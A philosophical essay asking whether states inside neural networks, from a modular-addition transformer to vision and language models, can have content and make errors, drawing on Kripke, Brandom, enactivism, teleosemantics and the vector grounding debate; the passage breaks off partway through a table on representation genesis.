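We can have all the data there is about one kind of neural network, so such a network can help us check whether the problem in Kripke's example is only that we need more data about the woman. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. This is addition on a dial with 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112, so 68 + 57 goes once round the dial and stops at 12. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues used 30%, about 3,830, for training and tested the network on the rest. It first memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

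They also worked out how the network did it. It turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The number k sets how far round a circle each step of the dial goes. The main network relied on five values of k, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, then for 68 + 57 the answer 12 has a total score of 5, and the answer 5 has about −0.43. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly.

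*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this change as one from "rote memorization to principled understanding". Suppose a network of this kind gives the right sum for 12,768 pairs but answers 5 for 68 + 57. It might be adding with one mistake or computing another function perfectly.

| Function the network might be computing | Answers that fit | Answers that don't |
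|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,768 | 1 |
| The same, except that 68 + 57 gives 5 | 12,769 | 0 |
| The same, except that 3 + 4 gives 0 | 12,767 | 2 |

Every input here has been tested, so the problem of finite dispositions no longer arises. The problem of error is as bad as before, because the full list records what the network answers for each pair but not what it should answer.

Jared Warren recently proposed that a human speaker means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, such as when she is not drunk or exhausted. Drunkenness or exhaustion can't explain the network's odd answer, which it gives every time. Its other answers are an overwhelming majority, but a majority also fits the function in the last row, which nobody would propose. If we instead choose the function that fits best, we get the one in the middle row,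 and the odd answer no longer counts as a mistake.

Even if all of a network's answers fit addition, they leave open which number each symbol stands for. The network receives its inputs as 113 distinct symbols in no particular order, and the researchers decided which symbol stands for which number. Suppose we read every symbol as twice its usual number. Then 68 becomes 136, which is 23 on the dial, 57 becomes 1, and the answer 12 becomes 24. This sum and the other 12,768 are still right. The same is true if we multiply by any number from 1 to 112, so the full list of sums fits 112 different readings of the symbols.

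Looking inside the network doesn't settle whether 5 is a mistake. The rotations favour 12, so some other part of the network must be raising the score for 5. An engineer would call that part a defect, while someone who thought the network was computing the function with the exception would call it the part that handles the exception, even though the two agreed about every weight and activation. Kripke similarly argued that whether a calculating machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended it to do. When Nanda and colleagues report that removing frequencies "improves" performance, they too are comparing the network's answers with sums that they supplied.

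The task also does not determine the mechanism. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found that transformers learn modular addition by either of two procedures. One, which they called the Clock, resembles how people read a clock, and the other, the Pizza, is unfamiliar but intelligible. Two networks could therefore give the same 12,769 answers by different methods.

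A community would add a practice of accepting some answers and correcting others. Suppose 113 households arranged in a ring share a well, and they use the network to work out who draws water 57 places after household 68. It answers 5. Household 12 complains, the neighbours count round the ring and agree, and somebody sends the network for repair. In this village 5 is a mistake. In another village, household 5 gave the land for the well and has always had that turn, so 5 is correct and an answer of 12 would bring complaints. The same network is therefore wrong in the first village and right in the second, though its weights are identical in both.

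But the villagers correct the answer on the screen, and they know nothing about rotations. If the internal rotation had reached the right angle for 12 but a later layer had made the model answer 5, we could not tell from their complaint whether the rotation had represented anything correctly.

### Are communities any better off?

Simon Blackburn in 1984 and Paul Boghossian in 1989 objected that a community's dispositions are finite, just like an individual's. People have only ever added finitely many numbers, so a function that differs from addition only for numbers no one has added fits every sum anyone has done. If one person's finite dispositions can't make them mean addition by "plus", it is hard to see how a larger finite collection could.

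Blackburn thought that the individual could answer the problem of finitude. A glass on Earth is fragile even though there are endless places where it could break and never will, such as Alpha Centauri. Perhaps a person's disposition to add extends in the same way to numbers she will never reach. Boghossian replied that the glass could go to Alpha Centauri without changing, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to do so now.

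The villagers at the well don't need to imagine any of this, because they could check all 12,769 pairs. Their difficulty is explaining how the whole village could be wrong. Suppose every household has the same blind spot and accepts 5. If being correct just means that the village agrees, then 5 is correct, and whatever seems right to the village is right. The village then has the same problem as the diarist. If the village can be wrong, something other than its agreement must set the standard. Most people believe that whole communities can be wrong, for instance when everyone in a village mistakes the dark shape in a field for a horse.

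One answer is that a practice is more than a sum of individuals. In his thesis *Models of Language*, Andrade-Lotero (2012) argues that linguistic information arises from interaction between members of a community and doesn't reduce to their individual properties. He compares it with the pressure of a gas, which physicists don't describe with an equation for each particle. The comparison supports studying language at its own level, but it doesn't answer Blackburn and Boghossian, because the particles' positions and speeds still determine the pressure. Similarly, if the individuals' dispositions leave open whether they mean plus or quus, their interactions only add more finite behaviour for the sceptic to reinterpret.

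Another weakness of Kripke's solution is that if there are no facts about which rule anyone follows, there are also no facts about whether the villagers follow their rule for deciding who counts as an adder. Boghossian, Anandi Hattiangadi and Alexander Miller all raise objections of this kind.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They argue that a model's training data correspond to the woman's past sums, and that good scores on a finite test never show which rule a model has learned. They distinguish a speaker, who is corrected by an ongoing practice, from a model under test, which is scored only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They add that a practice may determine which answers are correct without showing what ability produces them.

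In one experiment, researchers gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 sums right when the numbers had 5 digits and 39 of 100 when they had 35. Only 24 of the 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of steps. A correct answer therefore does not show that a model carried out the rule it was given.

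These results are evidence about the models' abilities, but they don't help us decide between plus and quus. Barman and colleagues say the plus/quus problem predicts a collapse on longer numbers, but Kripke's sceptic predicts no behaviour at all. A model that fails at 35 digits may be adding badly, and we call its answers failures because we already take the task to be addition. A model that succeeds at every length we try may still be computing a function that differs from addition on longer numbers.

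### The more natural function

The American philosopher David Lewis thought there was a simple answer to the sceptic. In 1983 he argued that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that when a person's use fits several candidates, she means the most natural one. On his view, adding is more natural than quadding because it treats large numbers the same way as small ones, whereas quadding "is worse by a disjunction".

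The strongest non-social reply to Kripke is that the simpler interpretation is the correct one. This gives the expected result for the network. Addition modulo 113 is simpler than the other function, which has an exception, so the answer 5 is a mistake even if no community is there to correct it. By the same reasoning, "horse" is a better interpretation than "horse or cow at night".

Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that a speaker usually knows what she means without first working out which hypothesis about her is simplest. That objection matters less for a network, because nobody supposes that the network knows what it means.

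A more serious difficulty is that natural functions fit many things that have no content. A planet's path is nearly an ellipse, which is a simpler curve than the exact path, but the planet makes no mistake when other planets pull it off the ellipse. Naturalness can help us choose between contents once we know that a state has one, but it doesn't explain why the network's deviation is an error and the planet's isn't. James Shaw's recent version has a similar gap. He holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular continuation of "the clearly good applications we make", so his account relies on some applications already being good.

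### Argument 3: commitments that others keep track of

While Kripke asked what makes an answer correct, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what separates a claim from a merely reliable response. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" when it sees something red, and may be as reliable as a person, but it can't use its squawk as a reason for anything or defend it against an objection. Salis (2022) writes in *The given and the hard problem of content* that Sellars concluded perceptual episodes alone can't justify perceptual knowledge, which also needs concepts and belongs to "the space of reasons".

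Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), turned this idea into a theory of content. Suppose a driver says that the tank is full. Her passenger treats her as committed to other claims, such as that they needn't stop for petrol. He also treats her as entitled to the claim, because she has just looked at the gauge. If he then points out that the gauge is stuck, she loses her entitlement and has to withdraw the claim or find another reason for it. Brandom calls this keeping score. On his theory, a sentence gets its content from what it commits a speaker to and what entitles her to it, and people create these commitments and entitlements by treating one another as having them.

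On this theory, a learned state has no content of its own. It may cause other states, but nobody treats it as having undertaken a commitment, and it can't treat anything else that way. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the theory to whole language models. Even when a model's output looks like an assertion, people decide whether it is correct, bear the responsibility for it, and give it whatever standing it has in a conversation. In some experiments, researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and the model sometimes reported it. Fenoglio accepts that these experiments show causal links between internal states and reports, but he denies that any behaviour could show that a model has made a commitment, because a commitment is a position in a practice and not a capacity. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position.

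Others use the theory more generously. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's approach suits language models because it explains meaning by inference between sentences, without requiring a prior link to the world. They connect truth for a model with human consensus, which reaches the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the answers they prefer more highly. Its training minimises the average of

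−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

where r is the score and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

This resembles scorekeeping because people's verdicts change what the model does, but the formula includes only which answer somebody preferred. It treats a preference for a polite falsehood over a blunt truth like any other preference, and it leaves out reasons, challenges and withdrawals. People judge whole answers, so they don't specify what any internal state is about.

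*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's vocabulary to make a smaller claim. It counts a text as overclaiming when the text's assertions are stronger than the entitlements behind them, for example when it presents disputed evidence as settled. This definition applies whether or not the model takes part in the practice, because readers may still build on the claim.

Critics of Brandom raise the quus problem again. If we describe a community without mentioning meanings, we find people making noises and approving or disapproving of one another's noises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this pattern also fits more than one interpretation. The community's members may sanction according to plus, or according to a function that differs from it in cases they have never met. Brandom describes the pattern in terms of what people are committed and entitled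 to, but philosophers dispute whether this picks out one interpretation.

Hannah Ginsborg's account is less social. She holds that a person means something by a word if they are disposed to use it in certain ways and take those uses to be appropriate, even if they don't first know a rule. She regards this sense of appropriateness as natural rather than created by a community, so the castaway could have a standard of her own. The addition network probably could not, because nothing we know about it suggests that it takes its own answers to be appropriate.

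The fuel gauge is also a problem for Brandom's theory, since it can be wrong without making any commitments. A defender can reply that the gauge's standard of correctness comes from its makers. But then a state can be wrong without itself taking part in a practice, and the remaining dispute is about where its standard can come from and whether the source must be a community.

### Argument 4: minds without content

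Hutto and Myin deny that mere correlation is ever content, and in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) they argue that most of what minds do doesn't involve content either. Hutto explained in an online discussion of the book that they count something as having content if it has conditions of satisfaction, ways the world must be for it to be accurate, and that correlations have no such conditions. On their view, an animal can respond very skilfully to signs that its ancestors' survival depended on without having any state that describes the world as being a certain way. Hutto pointed to robots that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s, which seem to get around without using internal descriptions of their surroundings. Hutto and Myin think content begins later, with language and the social practices that support it.

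A vision model's horse state would then be like one of the animal's signs. It could guide the model's output well or badly, but it would not represent a cow seen at night as a horse.

Gualtiero Piccinini's critical review, *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, started that discussion. He objected that the success of simple robots shows little about sophisticated abilities, such as an animal's ability to find food it has hidden in thousands of places. He also thought the dispute was partly about words. If scientists have a useful notion that falls short of the content of language, and Hutto and Myin refuse to call it representation, the scientists can call it "schmepresentation" and carry on. Hutto replied that the dispute was over whether these states have conditions of satisfaction at all, not just over a word. His reply is fair, because the same question arises about learned states.

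Another participant defended Dretske's appeal to learning. On this reading of Dretske, a state gets content when learning gives it control of behaviour because of what it correlates with. The state must therefore carry information before the learning starts, but it doesn't need to have content yet. Whether such learning can supply a standard of correctness is a question about the state's history rather than about a shared practice.

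Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. They demand that theories of basic minds explain content in terms of natural facts, and they reject every attempt, but they don't demand the same of theories of language. If they did, he argues, they would have to accept content in basic minds or deny it to language as well. Denying it to both would be semantic nihilism, the view that nothing means anything, which he calls unstable and unattractive. Piccinini similarly objects that their argument "proves too much".

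The charge is strong because villagers and their complaints are natural facts too. If a history of learning can't give a brain state conditions of satisfaction, Hutto and Myin have to explain what a history of villagers correcting one another adds. They can answer that correction involves treating a use as wrong, which no single brain state does. But to treat a use as wrong, somebody has to take it to be wrong, and taking it to be wrong already looks like a state with content. Unless they can describe correction without presupposing content, the practice will be as hard to explain as the content of brain states.

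### Does correctness imply an "ought"?

Brandom's argument and Kripke's third objection to dispositions both assume that a speaker who means something by a word ought to use it in certain ways. It might seem that only other people could enforce this "ought". Philosophers disagree about whether the assumption is true.

In a 2007 exchange with Georges Rey, Ralph Wedgwood argued that we can't say what a belief or a concept is without mentioning norms of rationality. In his view, someone with no disposition to reason properly with the concept "and", for example by inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold", would not have that concept. Daniel Whiting defends a norm for words. He argues that speakers are permitted to apply a word correctly and obliged not to apply it incorrectly, although other considerations can override the obligation.

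Rey replied that psychology can explain what people do by the causes and effects of their states, without needing norms to say what those states are. Hattiangadi argues that meeting a standard is different from being under an obligation. A child 1.10 metres tall doesn't meet the 1.20-metre standard for a fairground ride, but she has done nothing wrong. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss similarly argue that a correct belief is just a true one. It may be good to believe what is true, but that would be a further fact and not part of what gives the belief its content.

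Glüer and Wikforss also distinguish norms that would give words their meaning from norms that apply to words because they already have meaning. Only the first kind could answer Kripke's sceptic. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) answers the sceptic with the social norms of language but describes these norms as "grounded in meaning, rather than grounding meaning". If so, they cannot explain why "plus" means plus, because they apply only once the word has a meaning.

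The opponents of normativity seem to be right about the narrow point. The prankster who lied by shouting "Fire!" relied on the word's ordinary meaning, and he did wrong by trying to deceive people, not by misusing the word.

If having a correctness condition implies no "ought", an activation pattern could have content even though nobody can hold it to account. A language model could then contain true or false states even if Fenoglio is right that it has no commitments. Even Wedgwood's view doesn't require a community, since his norms are norms of reasoning. It would require the state to belong to a system disposed to reason with it in roughly the right way. A language model that draws conclusions comes closer to meeting this requirement than the addition network, which does little that deserves to be called reasoning.

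The sceptic's question remains, because it doesn't depend on an "ought". Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that if a sign has a meaning, something must settle which uses are correct. For the network that answers 5, we still need a fact that makes 12 the correct answer. The villagers can supply one for the number on the screen. They have never seen the rotations inside the network, so the fact for those would have to come from somewhere else. One candidate is training, in which a program compared the network's answers with the sums.

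## Can training supply a standard of correctness?

The program that trained the addition network had the correct sum for each training pair. If 68 + 57 was among the pairs, the program compared the network's answer with 12 and adjusted the weights whenever the two differed. It did this without relying on complaints from households. Perhaps this history makes 12 the correct answer for the network's internal states as well as for the number on the screen. Philosophers who hold teleosemantic theories, first developed for animals, derive standards of correctness from histories of selection and learning.

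### From the heart to the fly detector

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but hearts are for pumping. On the most common account, this is because hearts helped the ancestors of today's animals survive by pumping blood, not by making noise, and that is why today's animals have hearts. A component's etiological function is the effect that explains, through a history of selection or learning, why the component is there. A heart that has stopped still has its function, because stopping doesn't change what earlier hearts did, so a heart can fail to do what it is for even if nobody ever wanted it to pump.

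A frog's eye contains cells that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and when they fire, the frog snaps at the object. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the cells fire and the frog swallows the pellet. The teleosemantic explanation of this mistake has three steps:

1. Where frogs evolved, the firing of these cells carried thin information about flies.
2. Frogs with such cells caught more flies, so selection preserved the cells because they fired when a fly was near. That is their function.
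3. When the cells fire for a pellet, they fail to do what selection preserved them for. Unlike a heart's function, theirs concerns something outside the animal, so the failure is a misrepresentation.

The frog can make an error even when nothing in it is broken. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out that most sperm never reach an egg, although that is what sperm are for. Errors can even outnumber successes. If a rabbit bolts from 99 harmless rustles and one fox, its alarm was false 99 times, because only escapes from predators explain why rabbits have the alarm. The same reasoning makes it easy to explain the case of the bees and droneflies, which was so difficult for correlational theories. Only avoiding bees helped the predator's ancestors, so its alarm is false whenever a dronefly sets it off, even if that happens 60% of the time.

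Hutto and Myin reject the third step because they deny that an animal's response to a sign has content. The frog's cells meet the requirement for correctness if it only takes a condition under which their firing serves its function. But the frog's history may not be enough if content must also settle whether the target is a fly, a meal or a small dark thing.

### Millikan and Shea

In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan began with a signal's consumer, the part of the animal that uses the signal. The signal's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past success. In the frog, the firing guides the tongue and, through it, the stomach. The tongue and stomach did their jobs when there was food in front of the frog, so on this view the firing means roughly "food there", even if the cells aren't reliable food detectors. Karen Neander began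 instead with the cells that produce the signal. Their function is to respond to things that are small, dark and moving, so for her the firing means that something small, dark and moving is there. A pellet fits that description, so on her account the frog's cells made no mistake.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) broadens the kinds of history that can supply a standard of correctness. Roughly, Shea calls an outcome a "task function" of a system if the system produces it across a range of inputs and conditions, and if some process has stabilised that behaviour because of its consequences. The process can be natural selection or learning from feedback, for example, so a rat that has learned to press a lever for food has a task function that none of its ancestors had. A state's content is then the information that explains how the system achieves such outcomes. This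 need not be information about whatever the state correlates with most strongly, because that correlation may not explain any success.

### What gradient descent does to a state

Gradient descent is the method that adjusts a network's weights during training. The horse state shows how it could give a learned state a function. Suppose the vision model learns to say whether an image shows a horse. Let p be the probability it gives to "horse", and let y be 1 if the image's label is "horse" and 0 if it isn't. The state has an activation a, which is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, and a later layer multiplies a by a weight v. With the usual loss function, each image changes v by

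Δv = η (y − p) a

where η is a small number that sets the size of each adjustment. If the state doesn't fire, nothing happens to v. Suppose p is 0.6 whenever it does fire. Each horse then raises v by 0.4η, and each cow at night lowers it by 0.6η. The state fires on 380 horses and 40 night cows, so the total change is 152η − 24η = 128η.

The connection therefore grows because the state fires for horses, and despite its firing for cows. The same calculation pushes the weights that feed the state towards making it fire for horses and not for cows at night. Mutual information was higher for "horse or cow at night" than for "horse", but the cows don't help explain why the connection exists. By the standard of etiological function, the state's function is to fire for horses, so its 40 firings for cows are errors.

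However, y comes from labels. If the people who labelled the images had mistaken 30 of those 40 cows for horses, the total would be 410 × 0.4η − 10 × 0.6η = 158η, and most of the cows would have strengthened the connection. Training would then favour a state for whatever the labellers called a horse. Nobody decided what the state is about, but people's use of the word "horse" influenced how training shaped it.

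### The vector grounding problem

A language model is trained on text instead of such labels, which makes it harder to see how its states could acquire functions that concern the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that they can. Its title adapts the name of a problem from Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything beyond what people read into them. He imagined learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every unfamiliar word leads only to more unfamiliar words. Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but a model that has received only text seems to have no more contact with dogs or rainstorms than the reader of that dictionary.

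Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. It taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. Its messages about coconuts may read well, but it has never encountered a coconut, and the messages seem to mean something only to the castaways.

People use "grounding" for at least five things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, answers Harnad's question. Harnad's own solution was to link symbols to sensory images, but that connects one representation to another and doesn't explain what makes an image represent, for example, a dog. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something in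 the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

They think language models can easily meet the requirement about information. People write about the world they live in, so text carries traces of it, and a model that learns from text has an indirect causal link to what the text is about. Humans often rely on such links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

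The requirement about function is harder to meet. Their main argument concerns the training that follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In this later training, developers give the model feedback that rewards factual accuracy, among other things. Suppose a state helps the model answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra. The answer scores well because Canberra is in fact the capital, and the training preserves the state because of the information it carries. If the state later leads the model to name Canberra as the capital of New Zealand, it has failed by a standard of accuracy about the world.

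They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. States that track the pieces in a board game will help a model learn to predict legal moves, because the pieces determine which moves are legal. They also suggest that a prompt can give a model a task that involves the world. For example, someone gives it a few colour words with their numerical codes and asks for the code of another colour, and whether its answer is right depends on the colours. The model's weights don't change during this task, so it is harder to say what any selection has preserved.

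Cameras and robot bodies matter less on this account than one might expect, because what counts is the feedback that shaped a state.

| System | Feedback that shaped its states | World-involving functions, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière |
|---|---|---|
| Language model after pre-training only | The next piece of text | Perhaps, in limited domains such as board games |
| Language model trained further for accuracy | Scores for its answers | Yes |
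| CLIP, which matches images with captions | Whether an image and a caption belong together | Doubtful |
| SayCan, a robot directed by a language model | None from the robot's actions | Only those the language model already had |
| RT-2, a model trained further to control robots | How closely its actions match recorded demonstrations | Plausibly yes, with new ones from the robot training |

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

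Natural selection needs a population. Frogs differ from one another, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits that helped. Gradient descent usually works on a single network, calculating which way to move each weight to lower the loss, without any competition between networks. If functions come only from selection among variants, training may not provide any.

Shea's version accepts learning from feedback, so it doesn't require variants. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* likewise treats training as selection through learning. On such views, a component's effects must explain why it is there, and the sum of 128η is such an explanation. A gradient also involves a comparison with variants that nobody builds, because it measures how the loss would change if a weight were slightly larger or smaller.

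Many training procedures also resemble selection in that they shrink every weight a little at each step. If each step removes a thousandth of a weight, a connection that does nothing to lower the loss keeps about 37% of its strength after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. So a connection that is still strong at the end of a long run is there because the feedback kept renewing it.

This reply is limited because training explains the weights, and a state that a researcher finds may be a by-product of them. A direction in the model's activations could correlate with horses, and even affect the output a little, without having contributed to any success in training. Like the noise a heart makes, it would then have no function to fail at. To show that the state has a function, the researcher needs evidence that the training feedback acted on the model through it.

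When Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote about their paper on a philosophy blog, a reader asked how training differs from tuning an industrial controller. Engineers adjust a controller's settings until it behaves well, and nobody thinks it understands anything. A teleosemanticist can accept the comparison, since a controller's temperature reading can be wrong, as a fuel gauge's can. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that models have internal states with content, not that they have minds or understand language.

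### A function to track the world, or to predict text?

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) accepts that an indirect causal link to the world does not especially disadvantage a model, but doubts that the model's functions concern the world. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text even when the text is false, so a state that tracks the truth lowers the training loss only where people tend to write the truth.

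However, a state that has the function of predicting text can also have the function of tracking something else. The heart has the function of pumping blood and, by doing so, of supplying the body with oxygen. Similarly, a state can have the function of tracking a game board as a means of predicting the next move. But training favours a state that tracks the world only where the text depends closely on the world and the model has no easier way to predict it, such as from word patterns alone. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between contents about the world and "shallow" contents about language. It concludes that contents about the world are a live empirical possibility for models trained on text, but that a match between a model's structure and the world's is not enough to establish them.

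Grindrod also objects to the argument from later training, because it would be odd if "a relatively marginal procedure" determined whether the models have content when it isn't what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without any. This is a good reply, but most of a model's states form in pre-training, and later training barely changes many of them. To give these states a function, a teleosemanticist has to say that feedback can preserve a state without changing it. That seems defensible if the feedback would have weakened the state had the state led to false answers.

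A more serious problem is that the feedback often consists of people's opinions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that after pre-training a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and are mistaken about the facts in 50 of them. They will approve 950 answers if the model relies on a state that tracks the truth, and all 1,000 if it relies on one that tracks their beliefs. The feedback favours belief wherever the two differ, so if the network can detect the difference, it will learn to track belief.

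Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the raters' beliefs usually depend on the facts, so the facts still explain most of the 950 successes. That doesn't help with the other 50, where we most need to know what counts as an error. But some feedback doesn't depend on raters' beliefs. If a program runs the model's code and checks whether a list comes out sorted, the result depends on what the code does. Similarly, a robot's training can depend on whether it actually picks up the cup. The argument from later training is therefore stronger for models that learned from such tests than for models that learned only from people's approval.

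### Flies, food and small dark things

Where frogs evolved, most small, dark, moving things were flies and most flies were food. Selection favoured cells that responded to all three, so it isn't obvious which of the three the cells are for detecting. Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* something from selection *for* it. He described a toy in which balls fall through holes of different sizes, and only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because their size lets them through.

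This rules out properties that had no effect. It doesn't settle the frog's case, because the fly's small size and dark color made the cells fire, and its food value kept the frog alive. The same problem can arise in a network. Suppose every horse in the training images stood on grass, no other image showed grass, and a state came to fire in response to green texture. That state would also fire on a picture of an empty lawn.

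| Theory | Frog's cells fire for a pellet | "Horse" state fires for an empty lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan: what had to be there for the consumer to succeed | Error, no food | Error, no horse |
| Neander: what the detector has the function of responding to | Correct, a small dark moving thing | Correct, green texture |

Engineers can train a network again on different images, which nobody can do with frogs. If they add horses on sand, grass and horses no longer always go together, and a state for grass becomes less useful. That would show what a network of this design tends to learn. But it wouldn't settle what the original state was for, because grass and horses always went together in the original images, so y − p and a would have been the same on either reading.

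Researchers can also test a trained model on inputs that have some of the properties but not others. In the model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that this could be a feature for this bridge, for any bridge or for famous landmarks. Templeton and colleagues found that its strongest activations occur only when the Golden Gate Bridge is present, although similar bridges may activate it weakly. This is good evidence of what the feature responds to now, but it doesn't settle whether the weak responses are errors, because that depends on what training preserved the feature for.

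Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about finding a single determinate content. They regard theories of content as scientific theories, meant to explain what systems do. In the lawn example, a full explanation needs both rows of the table. The model outputs "horse" because the state responds to green texture, and this is a failure because training strengthened the state's connections when there was a horse. But anyone who wants to know whether the state itself was wrong must still choose between Millikan's and Neander's theories, and the training history doesn't determine which is correct.

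The addition network is an easier case, even if 68 + 57 was among the 70% of pairs left out of its training. Addition and "addition, except that 68 + 57 gives 5" would then fit its training history equally well. But training built the rotations because they gave the right sums, and they favour 12 for this pair too. The part that raises the score for 5 either helped with some other pairs or is a by-product, so training didn't preserve it for answering 5 here. This gives us a reason to call 5 a mistake without relying on the village, though we have to extend a function to a case outside the training history, as we do when we say that a heart is for pumping blood at an altitude its owner's ancestors never reached.

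### The same weights without the history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks and talks just as Davidson did, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. On a theory that ties content to history, his states aren't about anything when he first appears.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to a language model. They compare a model that has gone through pre-training and later training with one whose random starting weights are, by coincidence, identical to the trained model's. Every probe and intervention would give the same results in both. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that the states of the second model, the "Swamp LLM", represent nothing, because without a history of selection there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and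 others incorrect.

They also describe a model that goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with the same weights as a twin that was trained further. It has whatever functions pre-training can provide, but its states lack the functions that the twin's states got from later training. Even brief training would start to give a swamp model functions of its own.

Many people think that tying content to training history detaches it too much from what a system does. If two models answer every question the same way, it seems strange that one of them makes errors and the other can't. A teleosemanticist can answer that the models' histories explain something their weights alone do not. The trained model's answers fit the world because training adjusted its weights until they did, while the answers of a swamp model, which has the same weights but was never trained, fit by luck. Similarly,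 a stone might happen to be shaped like a key and open a lock, but nobody would call it a defective key if it jammed.

The theory implies that a downloaded copy of a model keeps the original's functions because training produced its weights, as an animal's heart inherits its function from its ancestors' hearts. However, developers often publish a model's weights without its training data. A researcher who has only the weights can measure what a state correlates with and what it causes, but she lacks the records that, on this theory, she would need to tell whether the state is wrong.

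Some philosophers therefore look for functions that don't depend on the past. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yetman and Williams have argued that a feature represents something if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and the way the model uses it explains the model's success. The *programme draft* for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology lists a talk by Iwan Williams called *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*. Such accounts still need a standard of success. A deployment function, which comes from the purpose people use a system for, is one way to provide it.

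### Representations of representations

The same programme lists Coelho Mollo as the author of *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a talk for 2 July 2026. Its abstract is more doubtful than the paper he wrote with Millière. Coelho Mollo compares three options:

- The best theories of representation in animals apply to current AI systems as they stand. He thinks this is unlikely to be a promising route, because most such systems have no direct causal contact with the world and it is unclear whether their training is the right kind of selection or learning.
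- The theories apply after important changes. He finds this plausible. The changed theory would have to accept indirect links to the world and processes other than natural selection.
- AI systems need a substantially different theory. He thinks this could be fruitful, but if the new theory also relies on causal links and selection, it is really a version of the second option. If it doesn't, researchers may lose their justification for studying AI systems with methods from cognitive science.

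The second option faces a further problem, because texts and photographs are representations that people made. Even if training is selection, it may have selected states for matching those representations rather than the world. A model's states would then represent only how certain groups of people represent the world. They could still be right or wrong, but that would depend on facts about people.

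The purpose of a copied map determines whether it represents the city or the old map. A cartographer who copies an old map of Utrecht for walkers makes a map of Utrecht, so if she copies a misplaced canal, her map is wrong about the city. An archivist who makes a facsimile of the same map has to reproduce the misplaced canal, and his copy would be wrong if he corrected it. Both copies depend on the old map in the same indirect way, so this dependence can't settle which of the two a copy represents.

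After pre-training, a language model is more like the facsimile, because the training penalises it for correcting a common mistake. Feedback that rewards accuracy makes it more like the walkers' map, but only if that feedback can contradict what people commonly write and believe. Whether Coelho Mollo's worry applies therefore depends on what a particular model's training rewarded, and the answer may differ from state to state within one model.

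### Does the explanation presuppose representation?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes a more general objection. She asks how a physical system that represents nothing comes to have representations in the first place, and she distinguishes three things that people often confuse:

| Wu's level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural information | A reliable link between two states of the world | Tree rings and a tree's age |
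| Statistical encoding | A state that compresses regularities in data | An activation vector in a language model |
| Content-manipulable representation | A state that a system uses according to what it is about, and that can misrepresent | A belief that it is raining |

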